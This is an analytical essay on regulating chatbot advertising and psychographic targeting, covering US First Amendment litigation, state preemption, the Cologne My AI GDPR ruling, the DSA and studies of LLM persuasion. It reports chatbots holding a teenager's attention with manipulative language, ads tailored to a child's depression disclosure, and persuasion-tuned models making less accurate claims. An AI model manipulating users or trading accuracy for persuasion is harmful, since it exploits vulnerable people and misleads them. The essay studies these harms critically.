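*Sorrell* protected human salespeople, but courts have only begun to consider whether the First Amendment covers words that no person wrote, and the best-known ruling leaves the question undecided. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, comparing its characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The company's lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to WUFT (2025), a Florida broadcaster.

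In May 2025 Conway held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She let most of the claims proceed. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

Many lawyers disagree. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide which answers an AI may give. Barthold, who has since joined the trade association NetChoice, developed the point at a Capitol Hill panel in September (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026). He compared a language model to a video camera, which has no rights but is still a tool of speech. Listeners have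 rights too, so he told the audience to think of censorship of chatbots "first and foremost, as attacks on you". He also counted a developer's choices about a chatbot's humour, or how firmly it contradicts users, as expression.

Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC, who spoke before Barthold on the same panel, was more cautious. She thought that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't, and that it is hard to tell which is which. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology agreed with Barthold about users' rights but pointed out that the First Amendment has never been absolute.

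In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago argues that the Constitution protects what a chatbot communicates, because a human reads it, but not how the system operates. A claim that a company released a sexualised product to minors without checking their ages challenges how the system operates. Dobson Santiago concedes that the distinction is weakest where it matters most, because when a system is built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is what it tells him.

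This line separates the targeting rules fairly well. A rule that keeps advertising software from reading the transcript governs how two systems connect and leaves the chatbot free to say anything. Washington's ban on chatbots feigning loneliness when a child tries to leave governs the words themselves, so it is more open to legal challenge, although the state has a strong interest in protecting children. Appeals to listeners' rights also help companies less here than elsewhere. A woman choosing between courses has an obvious interest in learning what they cost, but it is much harder to see her interest in having the seller choose its wording based on her insecurity.

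The Supreme Court left room for such a distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no editorial standard. Software that learns which phrase makes anxious people buy resembles those feeds.

Lower courts have lately been friendlier to regulators, mostly in cases about social networks. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, cover the decision as a defeat for free speech. In August a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises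 the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block content but not its decision to recommend it. If that distinction lasts, it will help states defend limits on personalisation.

NetChoice is still challenging state laws, including an Arkansas law against algorithms and design features that could cause addiction or suicide in October (MediaPost, 2026, *NetChoice To Court*) and New York's warning labels for online services in November (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). OpenAI has raised the First Amendment against a widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). An appeals court ruling that treated a chatbot's tailoring as protected expression would help the industry's case more than any of these trial rulings has hurt it. A decision upholding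 Utah's clause against a challenge based on *Sorrell* would badly weaken that case.

### Adaptation that people want

Educational psychologists have found that step-by-step worked examples help beginners but can slow down people who already know the subject, so a good tutor has to judge how much a student already knows. Someone frightened by a new diagnosis may want one fact at a time. A dyslexic user may do better with short sentences, and some autistic users prefer literal wording. Many users won't mention these needs, because they don't know that it would help or are tired of explaining.

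Broad rules could forbid some of this. The June version of the People-First model restricts inferring an emotional vulnerability, regardless of how the company uses the inference. If inferring a disability counts as processing health data, a chatbot may need consent before it shortens its sentences to suit a user who seems to have one. A New York bill, S9051, would bar chatbots from using personal pronouns or expressing opinions with minors, according to Baker Botts. That would make it hard for a chatbot to encourage a struggling ten-year-old, since even "I can see why that's confusing" would be illegal.

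The People-First model restricts more than selling people's data or using what they type to target advertising. It also restricts acting on a classification of the user beyond what an express request requires, which would affect a tutoring app with no advertisements. Ben Winters, who helped to write the model, was therefore too quick to tell Bloomberg Government that companies that do neither of the first two things "don't have anything to worry about".

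The better reply is a use limit like the model rule, which restricts only selling, campaigning and prolonging the chat. That removes most of the objection about usefulness, but it makes the rule look more like Vermont's, which also allowed every use except the disfavoured one. A flat ban on inferring emotion would treat marketers and tutors alike, so it might be easier to defend as even-handed, but it would be a much worse rule. Legislators who want to keep the helpful uses will have to rely on the privacy argument.

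Popularity is also weak evidence of benefit, since people often like flattery. A useful experiment would give one group a chatbot that adapts to traits it infers and another group a chatbot that adapts only to preferences they state. Some months later, researchers could compare how much students in each group had learned, or how much debt borrowers had paid off. If the second group did nearly as well as the first, a rule requiring an express request for adaptation would do users little harm. If the first group did much better, particularly people with disabilities they hadn't mentioned, the case against broad rules would be strong.

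### Fifty sets of rules

President Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" on AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, argued that a patchwork of state limits would drive away investment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI law there, answered that even the industry groups fighting his law had found that large companies would need to hire only one more person to comply (Ars Technica, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). But his law was not written for small companion apps. One more salary would be negligible for OpenAI, but it could be a tenth of such an app's budget.

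The industry wants preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has considered this several times. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House leaders then considered putting a similar block in the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in December.

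That month, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override those laws itself; only Congress or a court can. Its exemption for child safety is in the instructions for drafting federal legislation, so it doesn't formally stop the task force from suing over a law that protects children. In practice, though, the White House has pressed states to drop other AI bills while letting companion-chatbot bills for children proceed, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

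In 2026 the administration offered Congress online safety laws for children, protection against AI replicas of people, and age verification in return for preemption of state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the talks, said through a spokesperson that the package would not override every law on AI or child safety (Axios, *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026). A separate draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would probably not have affected rules on chatbot advertising, because those govern how companies use a model.

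The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, a package unrelated to the European proposal with the same initials, in late June. It lets states adopt stronger protections and leaves out AI preemption, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*. Senator Maria Cantwell still feared that its wording would block lawsuits over harmful design (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026).

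A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws and given AI companies a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won both chambers in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. In early December state chatbot laws were still in force.

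A federal law that included the exemption for child safety would spare California's SB 1119, which limits advertising to minors. But it could remove Utah's clause, which also protects adults and is the only state rule that plainly forbids fitting an advertisement to what an adult has told a chatbot. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* notes that it is unclear whether general privacy laws would also be preempted. Some adults might therefore lose even their opt-outs.

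Two state laws that no single product can satisfy would support the fragmentation argument, as would companies withdrawing chatbots from some states but not others. Google and Meta withdrew political advertising from the EU to avoid one regulation that applied in all 27 countries, so their exit is evidence about strict rules, not divergent ones. If companies build to the strictest state's standard and sell the same chatbot everywhere, the cost of fragmentation is small. Users in lenient states would then get protections that their own legislators never passed, which some opponents of the strict laws object to.

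## Do the data rules reach an inference made during a conversation?

Lawmakers wrote most limits on input data for companies that gather information first and use it later. A chatbot can do both in a single reply, so it isn't obvious that these limits apply. The best evidence from a court so far concerns My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. On 17 September 2026, the Regional Court of Cologne ruled (case 33 O 120/24) that Snapchat's operator may not keep using what people tell My AI for advertising in the way it had been.

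### The My AI judgment

vzbv, the umbrella body of Germany's consumer advice centres, sued Snap Group Limited, the London subsidiary that contracts with Snapchat's German users. Users had to confirm a notice before they could use My AI. In the notice, which Landgericht Köln (2026) reproduces, Snap told them that the chatbot could use the information they gave it to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements. Schebitz (2026), in *Snapchat My AI*, points out that users could respond only by pressing "Okay".

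Snap first argued that its American parent collected the data, so vzbv had sued the wrong company. It also claimed a legitimate interest in using the chats, which the GDPR accepts as a ground for processing ordinary personal data without consent unless people's own interests outweigh it. It denied processing any sensitive data. Finally, it argued that users volunteer sensitive details so freely that they practically force them on the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), a digital rights group's account of the case.

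That last argument matters most for live inference, because a chatbot learns nearly everything from what users volunteer. The court rejected it. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, quotes much of the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 9 of the GDPR, on special categories of data, takes priority over the law's general legal grounds. A company that processes sensitive data can't fall back on its legitimate interests.
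2. This also holds when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together.
3. People do tell My AI sensitive things. It greets new users by inviting all sorts of questions. Snap has a page advising against sharing confidential details, but most users will never see it, and it is only advice. Users as young as 13 are even more likely to share such details.
4. It makes no difference whether users offered the information or the chatbot asked for it.

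Snap therefore needed explicit consent and didn't have it.

The second step matters most for psychographic targeting. It comes from the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on Meta, which treats a whole set of data as sensitive if a company collects it in one block and any item in it is sensitive. A chatbot company can't know in advance who will mention a diagnosis, so on this reasoning it needs explicit consent before using anyone's chats for advertising. The woman choosing between two spreadsheet courses would benefit too, even though she revealed nothing on the Article 9 list, because the Cologne judges looked at what the chatbot invites people to disclose and not at what any one person typed.

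A company could try to avoid this with a filter that removes sensitive statements before the advertising system reads the chats. The Court of Justice's reasoning might allow this, since it concerned data that a company can't separate when it collects them. But such a filter would delete "I take antidepressants" and let through "the beginners' course is probably safer", even though psychographic targeting relies on remarks like the second.

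The court prohibited Snap Group from processing My AI data for advertising, in the way the notice described, without a legal ground. The company also may not obtain consent to advertising through pre-ticked boxes or preselect alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts. Snap denied ever showing minors such advertisements, but the court considered the preselection unlawful either way. Each breach can cost the company up to €250,000.

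Rijo (2026), in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*, observes that the order is narrow in form but not in its reasoning. Each prohibition refers to one screenshot, so Snap could argue that a redesigned notice falls outside it. Snap could also resume using the chats once it has a legal ground, for example by asking users properly. For sensitive data about a child under 16, it would need a parent's agreement (Hesse, 2026, *Landgericht Köln*). vzbv can enforce the prohibitions now if it deposits €20,000 as security, but the judgment isn't final and Snap plans to contest it.

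The order also covers only advertising, so it still lets My AI infer that a girl is lonely and choose its next sentence accordingly. The judges' reasoning could extend beyond advertising, because Article 9 has no exception for data that a company needs to perform a contract. If a chatbot's conversations are sensitive data as a whole, its owner needs explicit consent (or another of the ten exceptions) even to answer a question. A company could ask for that consent when people sign up, as long as it asked about advertising separately.

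### Warnings from regulators, and a test of DeepAI

A consumer group brought the My AI case. Germany's federal data protection commissioner and the data protection authority for North Rhine-Westphalia each helped by sending the court a written statement, and Rijo reports that the judges expressly adopted reasoning from both.

On 1 October 2026, Lower Saxony's data protection authority publicly warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026). The warning is not binding, and the authority has limited power over OpenAI, the largest company concerned, because OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin and the Irish authority normally leads GDPR cases against it. The European Commission is investigating Snapchat under the Digital Services Act (DSA), partly over an age check that a child can pass by typing a false date of birth. According to the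 law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the Commission has also received questions about the transparency and targeting of ChatGPT's advertisements. None of these actions seems to have led to a fine for advertising in a chatbot.

The Capitol Forum's *Privacy Policy* (2026) shows what such advertising can look like. In March 2026, a reporter for the American news service opened more than 50 chats with DeepAI, a free chatbot that doesn't require an account. In each one the reporter claimed to be 12 and raised a subject such as health, religion, sexual orientation or immigration status. Advertisements appeared under the answers to 45 of 52 prompts. When the reporter posed as a "12-year-old boy struggling with depression" and asked about medication, an advertisement appeared for a $39.99 meditation course that had one previous student and promised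 to end clinical depression.

DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, said the advertisements looked so well aimed because software generates them in near real time from the user's prompt and the product on offer. He said the brands never receive users' messages. Amazon called the advertisements for its Audible service unauthorised and blamed third parties for misusing its links.

One reporter ran this test over six days and stated every trait outright, so it is good evidence that software fitted advertisements to disclosures, but no evidence that the software inferred anything the child hadn't written. It also illustrates the main legal problem with case 2, in which the chatbot's owner places an advertisement beside the answer. COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from under-13s, with an exception that covers contextual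 advertising. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay argued that these advertisements don't qualify for the exception because they are based directly on what the child typed. Baragona didn't believe that they broke the law.

Hinkle has the better argument, because the context in a chat is the user's own account of herself. On an ordinary website, the context is an article that somebody else wrote, and everyone who opens it gives the advertiser the same information.

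### What the EU's designation of ChatGPT covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

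The DSA's two bans on profile-based advertising, one covering special categories of data and the other known minors, apply to online platforms. ChatGPT was designated as a search engine, which is a separate category, so its designation doesn't trigger those bans. Reddit and Roblox, designated the same day, count as platforms because their users create and share content publicly, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Private conversations with ChatGPT aren't shared with the public. The best argument for also treating ChatGPT as a platform is that people can build custom versions of it and publish them for others to use. OpenAI could reply that this is a minor feature, and that the DSA's definition of a platform disregards minor features.

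ChatGPT's DSA designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to minors, mental well-being and elections, submit to independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, OpenAI must also include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable archive of its advertisements. Large search engines must also offer a recommender system option that does not use profiling, according to Search Engine Journal (2026).

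It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it searches the web to answer some questions but not others. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat without search could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the strictest rules didn't apply when the woman asked about her email without triggering a search.

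The DSA may already cover some chatbots inside social networks. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reports that in February 2026, before it decided on ChatGPT, the Commission took the view that the DSA can cover an AI model built into a service it has already designated. That would include Grok on X, and arguably Meta AI on Instagram. It is less clear whether it would include Snapchat's My AI, because Snapchat's designation rests on its social networking features and not its private messaging, and a conversation with My AI looks more like a private message.

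### Five points that decide whether a rule applies

**Personal data.** This is the easiest of the five under the GDPR. What a signed-in user types is information about an identifiable person, and processing includes using data as well as storing it. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, so assessments of someone count too. The GDPR applies even if the model never writes down an inference such as "anxious", because the chat it processed was already personal data.

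The GDPR's definition of profiling requires an evaluation or prediction about a person, but not a stored profile. Suppose an advertising system has two spreadsheet ads that pay the same per click. If it shows them in turn to everyone who asks about spreadsheets, it is only matching a topic. But suppose it estimates from one user's messages that she has a 4% chance of clicking on the ad promising that nobody will laugh at her and a 1% chance of clicking on the other, so it shows her the first. It has then predicted her behaviour from her own words, which fits the definition well. Companies might answer that they are predicting how the conversation will go, not how the person will behave. That distinction seems thin when there is only one person in the conversation, but no European court has ruled on it.

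Under the DSA, something is an advertisement only if a platform presents it in return for payment. A sponsored recommendation inside an answer counts as an advertisement if the service is a platform. An assistant's own opinion doesn't, and neither does its owner's unpaid promotion of a premium plan. The EU's political advertising law is broader because it also covers an organisation's in-house promotion of its own message.

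In Case 1, where chats are used to select advertisements in another product, the advertisements usually appear on a social network, so the DSA's bans apply to them whether or not the chatbot is an online platform. In the other cases, the bans can apply only if the chatbot itself qualifies as one.

**Consent.** The "Okay" button got consent wrong because it offered no way to say no. OpenAI has been more careful. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, describes the three modes in its EU privacy policy. Personalised advertisements, which can draw on past chats, require consent. Engage's *ChatGPT lancia l'adv nel Regno Unito e definisce la policy pubblicitaria* (2026) describes this consent as explicit, which is the kind Article 9 requires. OpenAI relies on its legitimate interests for "generic" advertisements, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. The policy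 also mentions a free version without advertisements, subject to further limits.

OpenAI's legal risk lies in the generic mode. If other courts follow Cologne, legitimate interests won't be a sufficient legal basis for processing a chat that reveals the user's health, religion or politics, and perhaps not for processing any chat. OpenAI keeps advertisements out of conversations about health and politics, but its software must process those conversations to identify them. A court might well accept this processing because it protects the user.

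### The four cases under each rule

European rules cover more of the four cases than American ones, but often with a question attached.

| EU rule | Case 1: chats select ads elsewhere | Case 2: ad beside the answer | Case 3: sponsor inside the answer | Case 4: the assistant's own persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies; explicit consent needed if chats hold sensitive data | Applies; companies and the Cologne reasoning differ on the legal ground | Applies; selling is a separate purpose from answering | Applies, but the user asked for the answer, so few limits follow |
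| DSA advertising bans | Apply on social networks, for sensitive data and known minors | Only if the chatbot is a platform and reading the chat is profiling | Same doubts as case 2 | Don't apply; nobody pays |
| Regulation 2024/900, political messages only | Applies; separate explicit consent, no profiling with sensitive data | Applies if personal data decide who sees the ad | Unclear; the wording varies, but the recipient is fixed | Only if the company designed the assistant to sway a vote or law |
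| AI Act, Article 5 | Only with manipulation or exploitation, and significant harm | Same | Same; a hidden sponsor would help prove deception | Same; needs no sponsor |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Applies if the ad exploits a vulnerable moment | Same | Applies, especially if the company hides the payment | Only if the assistant is selling something |

In the American table, the answer depends much more on who the user is and what the chatbot is for.

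| US rule | Case 1: chats select ads elsewhere | Case 2: ad beside the answer | Case 3: sponsor inside the answer | Case 4: the assistant's own persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception law | Only if the company misdescribed the practice | Same | Applies to hidden payment or a broken promise | Rarely; companies have promised little |
| Virginia-style opt-outs | Excluded; the company uses its own services' data | Excluded; the ad fits the current query | Excluded; the user asked for information | Not advertising |
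| Maryland, sensitive data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if strictly necessary to the answer |
| Utah HB 452, mental health chatbots | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the recommendation counts as an ad | Doesn't apply |
| California SB 1119, minors, from July 2027 | Forbidden | Only ads based on stated interests and a few basic facts | Unclear if the child asked for a recommendation | Limits on stored memory only |

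The older rules work best in case 1 because it still uses the older process. The chat is a record that the company moves from one product to another, and an investigator can find the connection. When a rule doesn't reach case 1, as with Virginia's opt-out, it is because legislators chose not to cover a company's use of its own customers' data, not because of a technical obstacle.

Cases 2 and 3 are contested because the advertisement appears in the same conversation as the evidence about the user. Sponsored Agents, the chats with a business that open when a ChatGPT user clicks on an advertisement, make the question harder. The DSA restricts presenting advertisements based on profiling, but a sponsor's agent is presented before it learns anything about the user, and then adapts to them over twenty messages. Either each message is a new advertisement, or the profiling happens too late for the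 restriction to apply. The first reading fits the ban better, though its drafters can't have had it in mind.

In case 4 nobody has bought anything and the user requested the advice. The GDPR still applies to the processing, including its duty to process data fairly. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, fairness means, among other things, that companies shouldn't exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. An authority could use that against an assistant that shames a nervous woman into the harder course. That would be a bold case, since the company could show that it processed her words for the purpose she intended.

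### Gaps that interpretation could close

Several of the doubts in the tables need only a clear answer from a regulator or a court. Data protection authorities could confirm that choosing an advertisement by predicting one user's reaction to it is profiling, even when the system keeps no information about her afterward. They could also decide whether the Cologne reasoning covers advertisements based on the current chat. The Commission could decide whether publishing custom chatbots makes ChatGPT a platform, and add to its political advertising guidelines that rewording a message for one voter is a form of targeting.

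Authorities could also go too far by treating every sign of worry as health data, which would bring neuroticism scores under Article 9 without any new law. A company would then need explicit consent before its chatbot could be gentle with someone who seemed nervous, and if it asked everyone at sign-up, nearly all of them would probably agree. The word "health" would lose much of its meaning for little gain. It would be easier to defend a narrower reading, in which a guess becomes health data when the company uses it as a stand-in for a disorder such as anxiety.

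American courts have less room to extend existing law to these inferences. A court could hold that a forty-message conversation is not a "search query" under Virginia's law, but the law's definition of targeted advertising also excludes ads based on a visit to a website or app, and any chat is such a visit. Deception law doesn't apply to a company that openly describes what it does.

### Gaps that need new law

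Courts cannot add personality to the list in Article 9 of the GDPR, or extend the DSA's advertising bans to search engines when the text names only platforms. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply both bans to any trader, which would cover search engines but would not add personality to the list.

To cover inferences made during a conversation, legislators in the United States would have to rewrite the exclusions for a company's own data and for current context, or follow Utah and ban the use of conversations outright. The People-First bill would impose such a ban on all chatbots, which would also rule out ordinary contextual advertising.

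Case 4 needs a different kind of rule because it has no buyer. A law would have to restrict using someone's fear to change her mind even when the chatbot's owner earns nothing from it, but still allow a chatbot to firmly tell a frightened man to see a doctor. The EU's proposed rules on emotional dependence come closest, but they protect minors. An adult whose assistant plays on her wish not to be the slow one on her team could invoke the GDPR's duty of fairness, though no authority seems to have applied it to a chatbot's tone. She could also invoke the AI Act's ban on manipulation if she could show that taking the wrong course caused her significant harm.

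## Does tailoring to inferred traits make a chatbot more persuasive?

Rules on psychographic targeting assume that a company that knows a person's traits can persuade her more easily than one that doesn't. If knowing her traits helps only slightly or not at all, limits on using them miss most of a chatbot's influence. American companies could also use evidence of this to challenge the limits in court.

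To test whether tailoring makes a chatbot more persuasive, researchers need it to argue for the same thing with two groups but tailor its words to each person in only one of them. If opinions move 9 points on a 100-point scale in the tailored group and 8 in the other, tailoring added 1 point. Many studies make a different comparison. Some compare a message that matches people's traits with one written for the opposite sort of person, which makes tailoring look more effective than it is. Suppose a plain advertisement sells to 10 people in 1,000, a matched one to 11 and a mismatched one to 8. Tailoring has raised sales by 10%, but a researcher who compared only the matched and mismatched versions would report a rise of nearly 40%.

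### Advertisements and single messages

The best-known evidence for psychographic targeting appeared in 2017, a few months before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues ran advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Facebook didn't sell audiences by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages associated with a trait. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, they showed about 3.1 million women either lively advertisements written for extraverts or quiet ones written for introverts. Women whose advertisement matched the personality inferred from their likes were about 50% more likely to buy. The effect was tiny in absolute terms, because the whole campaign produced only 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 women.

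Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and her colleagues had not randomised who saw which advertisement. Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the members of the chosen audience it predicts are most likely to respond. The lively and quiet versions may therefore have reached different kinds of women within the same audience, which could explain some of the difference in sales. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain why each version did best with its own audience. They may be right, but only random delivery could settle the question. The beauty campaign also had no untailored advertisement for comparison.

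Language models later made it cheap to write a different version for each person, and researchers turned to surveys, where they could randomise. In four studies with 1,788 people, Matz and other colleagues (2024) found that messages an early ChatGPT wrote to suit a psychological profile seemed more persuasive than messages that didn't suit it. Most participants only rated the messages, though, and people can rate a message highly without changing their minds.

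Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of people in a sample of 8,587 and had it write each of them a message on a political issue. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points on average, and untailored ones by 6.20. The difference was small enough to be chance, so tailoring seems to have added nothing the researchers could detect.

AI-written advertisements have also done well against human ones. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested advertisements aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time and the human expert's 48.9%, a statistical tie. A second experiment with 800 people used general appeals instead, such as expert authority or the popularity of a product, and the AI's advertisements won 59.1% of the time. Both experiments compared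 AI with human authors, and the second added images, so the results don't show that general appeals work better than tailored ones. The tie matters mainly for cost. If software writes tailored advertisements as well as an agency does, for almost nothing, companies may use them even if the gain per person is very small.

### What a conversation adds

Francesco Salvi and three colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. They gave some of the opponents the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two weren't equally persuasive. That percentage is calculated from the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate, which were 81.2% higher for those who faced the tailored GPT-4 than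 for those who faced a person (1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644).

Without the personal information, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller and could have been due to chance. This is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks, because the study's main figure compares tailored GPT-4 with human debaters, not with untailored GPT-4. One lead can be statistically reliable and the other not, even when the two versions of GPT-4 hardly differ in persuasiveness.

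The largest test so far makes the right comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a set position on a political issue. People rated their agreement before and after conversations that averaged nine minutes. The researchers tailored the models in three ways:

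- They put the person's starting opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on persuasive conversations, together with these opinions and nine demographic and political facts about each person.
- They trained scoring software on the same personal data to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more candidate replies.

Taken together, the three methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than 1. The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points, so tailoring accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect. Other changes made a much bigger difference. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument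 in terms of the listener's own values, was one of the instructions that worked less well than simply asking the model to be persuasive.

Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but when the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

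The models in this study, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now out of date. A stronger model might make better use of a profile, or it might be so persuasive without one that a profile adds even less.

Before the American presidential election of 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 people talk with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points among opposing voters. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes the team's findings on tailoring. In three experiments, every chatbot tailored its answers to the participant's stated political preferences, and personalisation seemed to be the most effective tactic when the researchers analysed the results afterwards.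 They then ran a fourth experiment with a group that received untailored answers, and found no significant difference between the groups. Personalisation may have seemed effective in the earlier analysis because chatbots personalise more with people who say more about themselves and are readier to listen.

### Circumstances and personality

Two experiments from 2026 used GPT-5.4, a newer model that has since been overtaken, and reached opposite results. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked 240 people to rank three anonymised drug companies as investments, discuss them with a chatbot, and rank them again. The researchers had picked companies for which any order was defensible. Before each conversation, they assigned the chatbot one of the six possible orders to argue for, without regard to the participant.

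The researchers then varied two kinds of tailoring separately. Style tailoring used scores from a Big Five questionnaire to set the length, tone and punctuation of the replies, so very extraverted people got exclamation marks and emojis. Context tailoring used a survey of people's values, along with their age, job, income, household and location, to frame the argument. Someone who valued security might be told that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

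Matching the chatbot's style to people's personalities made no reliable difference. Tailoring to context made a large difference, with 71 of 120 people changing their ranking, compared with 42 of 120 without it. The odds of moving further towards the chatbot's order roughly doubled, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4 times. Context tailoring had this effect even though people noticed it. They said the chatbot had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more correct, trustworthy or likeable.

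In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 407 participants read experts' advice to approve an invented town's budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. They made a decision, then talked with a chatbot that argued against the experts. In some groups the chatbot explained everything through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and in some it was warm, with praise and emojis. The plain, neutral chatbot persuaded people most. Tailoring and warmth each made the chatbot less persuasive, and combining them brought its effect back up, but not above the plain version's. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds.

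The kind of information the chatbot used probably explains the contrast. A person's income and age bear on how much risk she should take with her savings, so an argument that mentions them gives her something relevant to consider. Whether she bakes has no bearing on a flood barrier, and explaining the barrier in terms of ovens may seem patronising. If so, tailoring helps when a fact about the person gives her a reason for the choice, and does little otherwise. Personality would usually not provide such a reason, but it sometimes can. For example, someone who worries a lot has a reason to prefer a course with refunds.

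Rahman and colleagues can't say which information produced the effect, because the chatbot used values and circumstances together. If it was the values, their result supports fears about psychographic targeting. If it was income or household size, the chatbot was doing something closer to ordinary demographic targeting within a conversation.

When people talk to a chatbot repeatedly, tailoring can put them off at first. For *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had their answers to a long survey, another's had their earlier conversations, and a third's had no information about them. After the first day, people in both personalised groups were about 0.4 standard deviations less inclined to follow the advice than the third group. The survey group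 later partly caught up. The second group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to use on the first day, so that group's early difference must come from the chatbot's instructions to personalise. Neither personalised group felt closer to its chatbot than the third group did.

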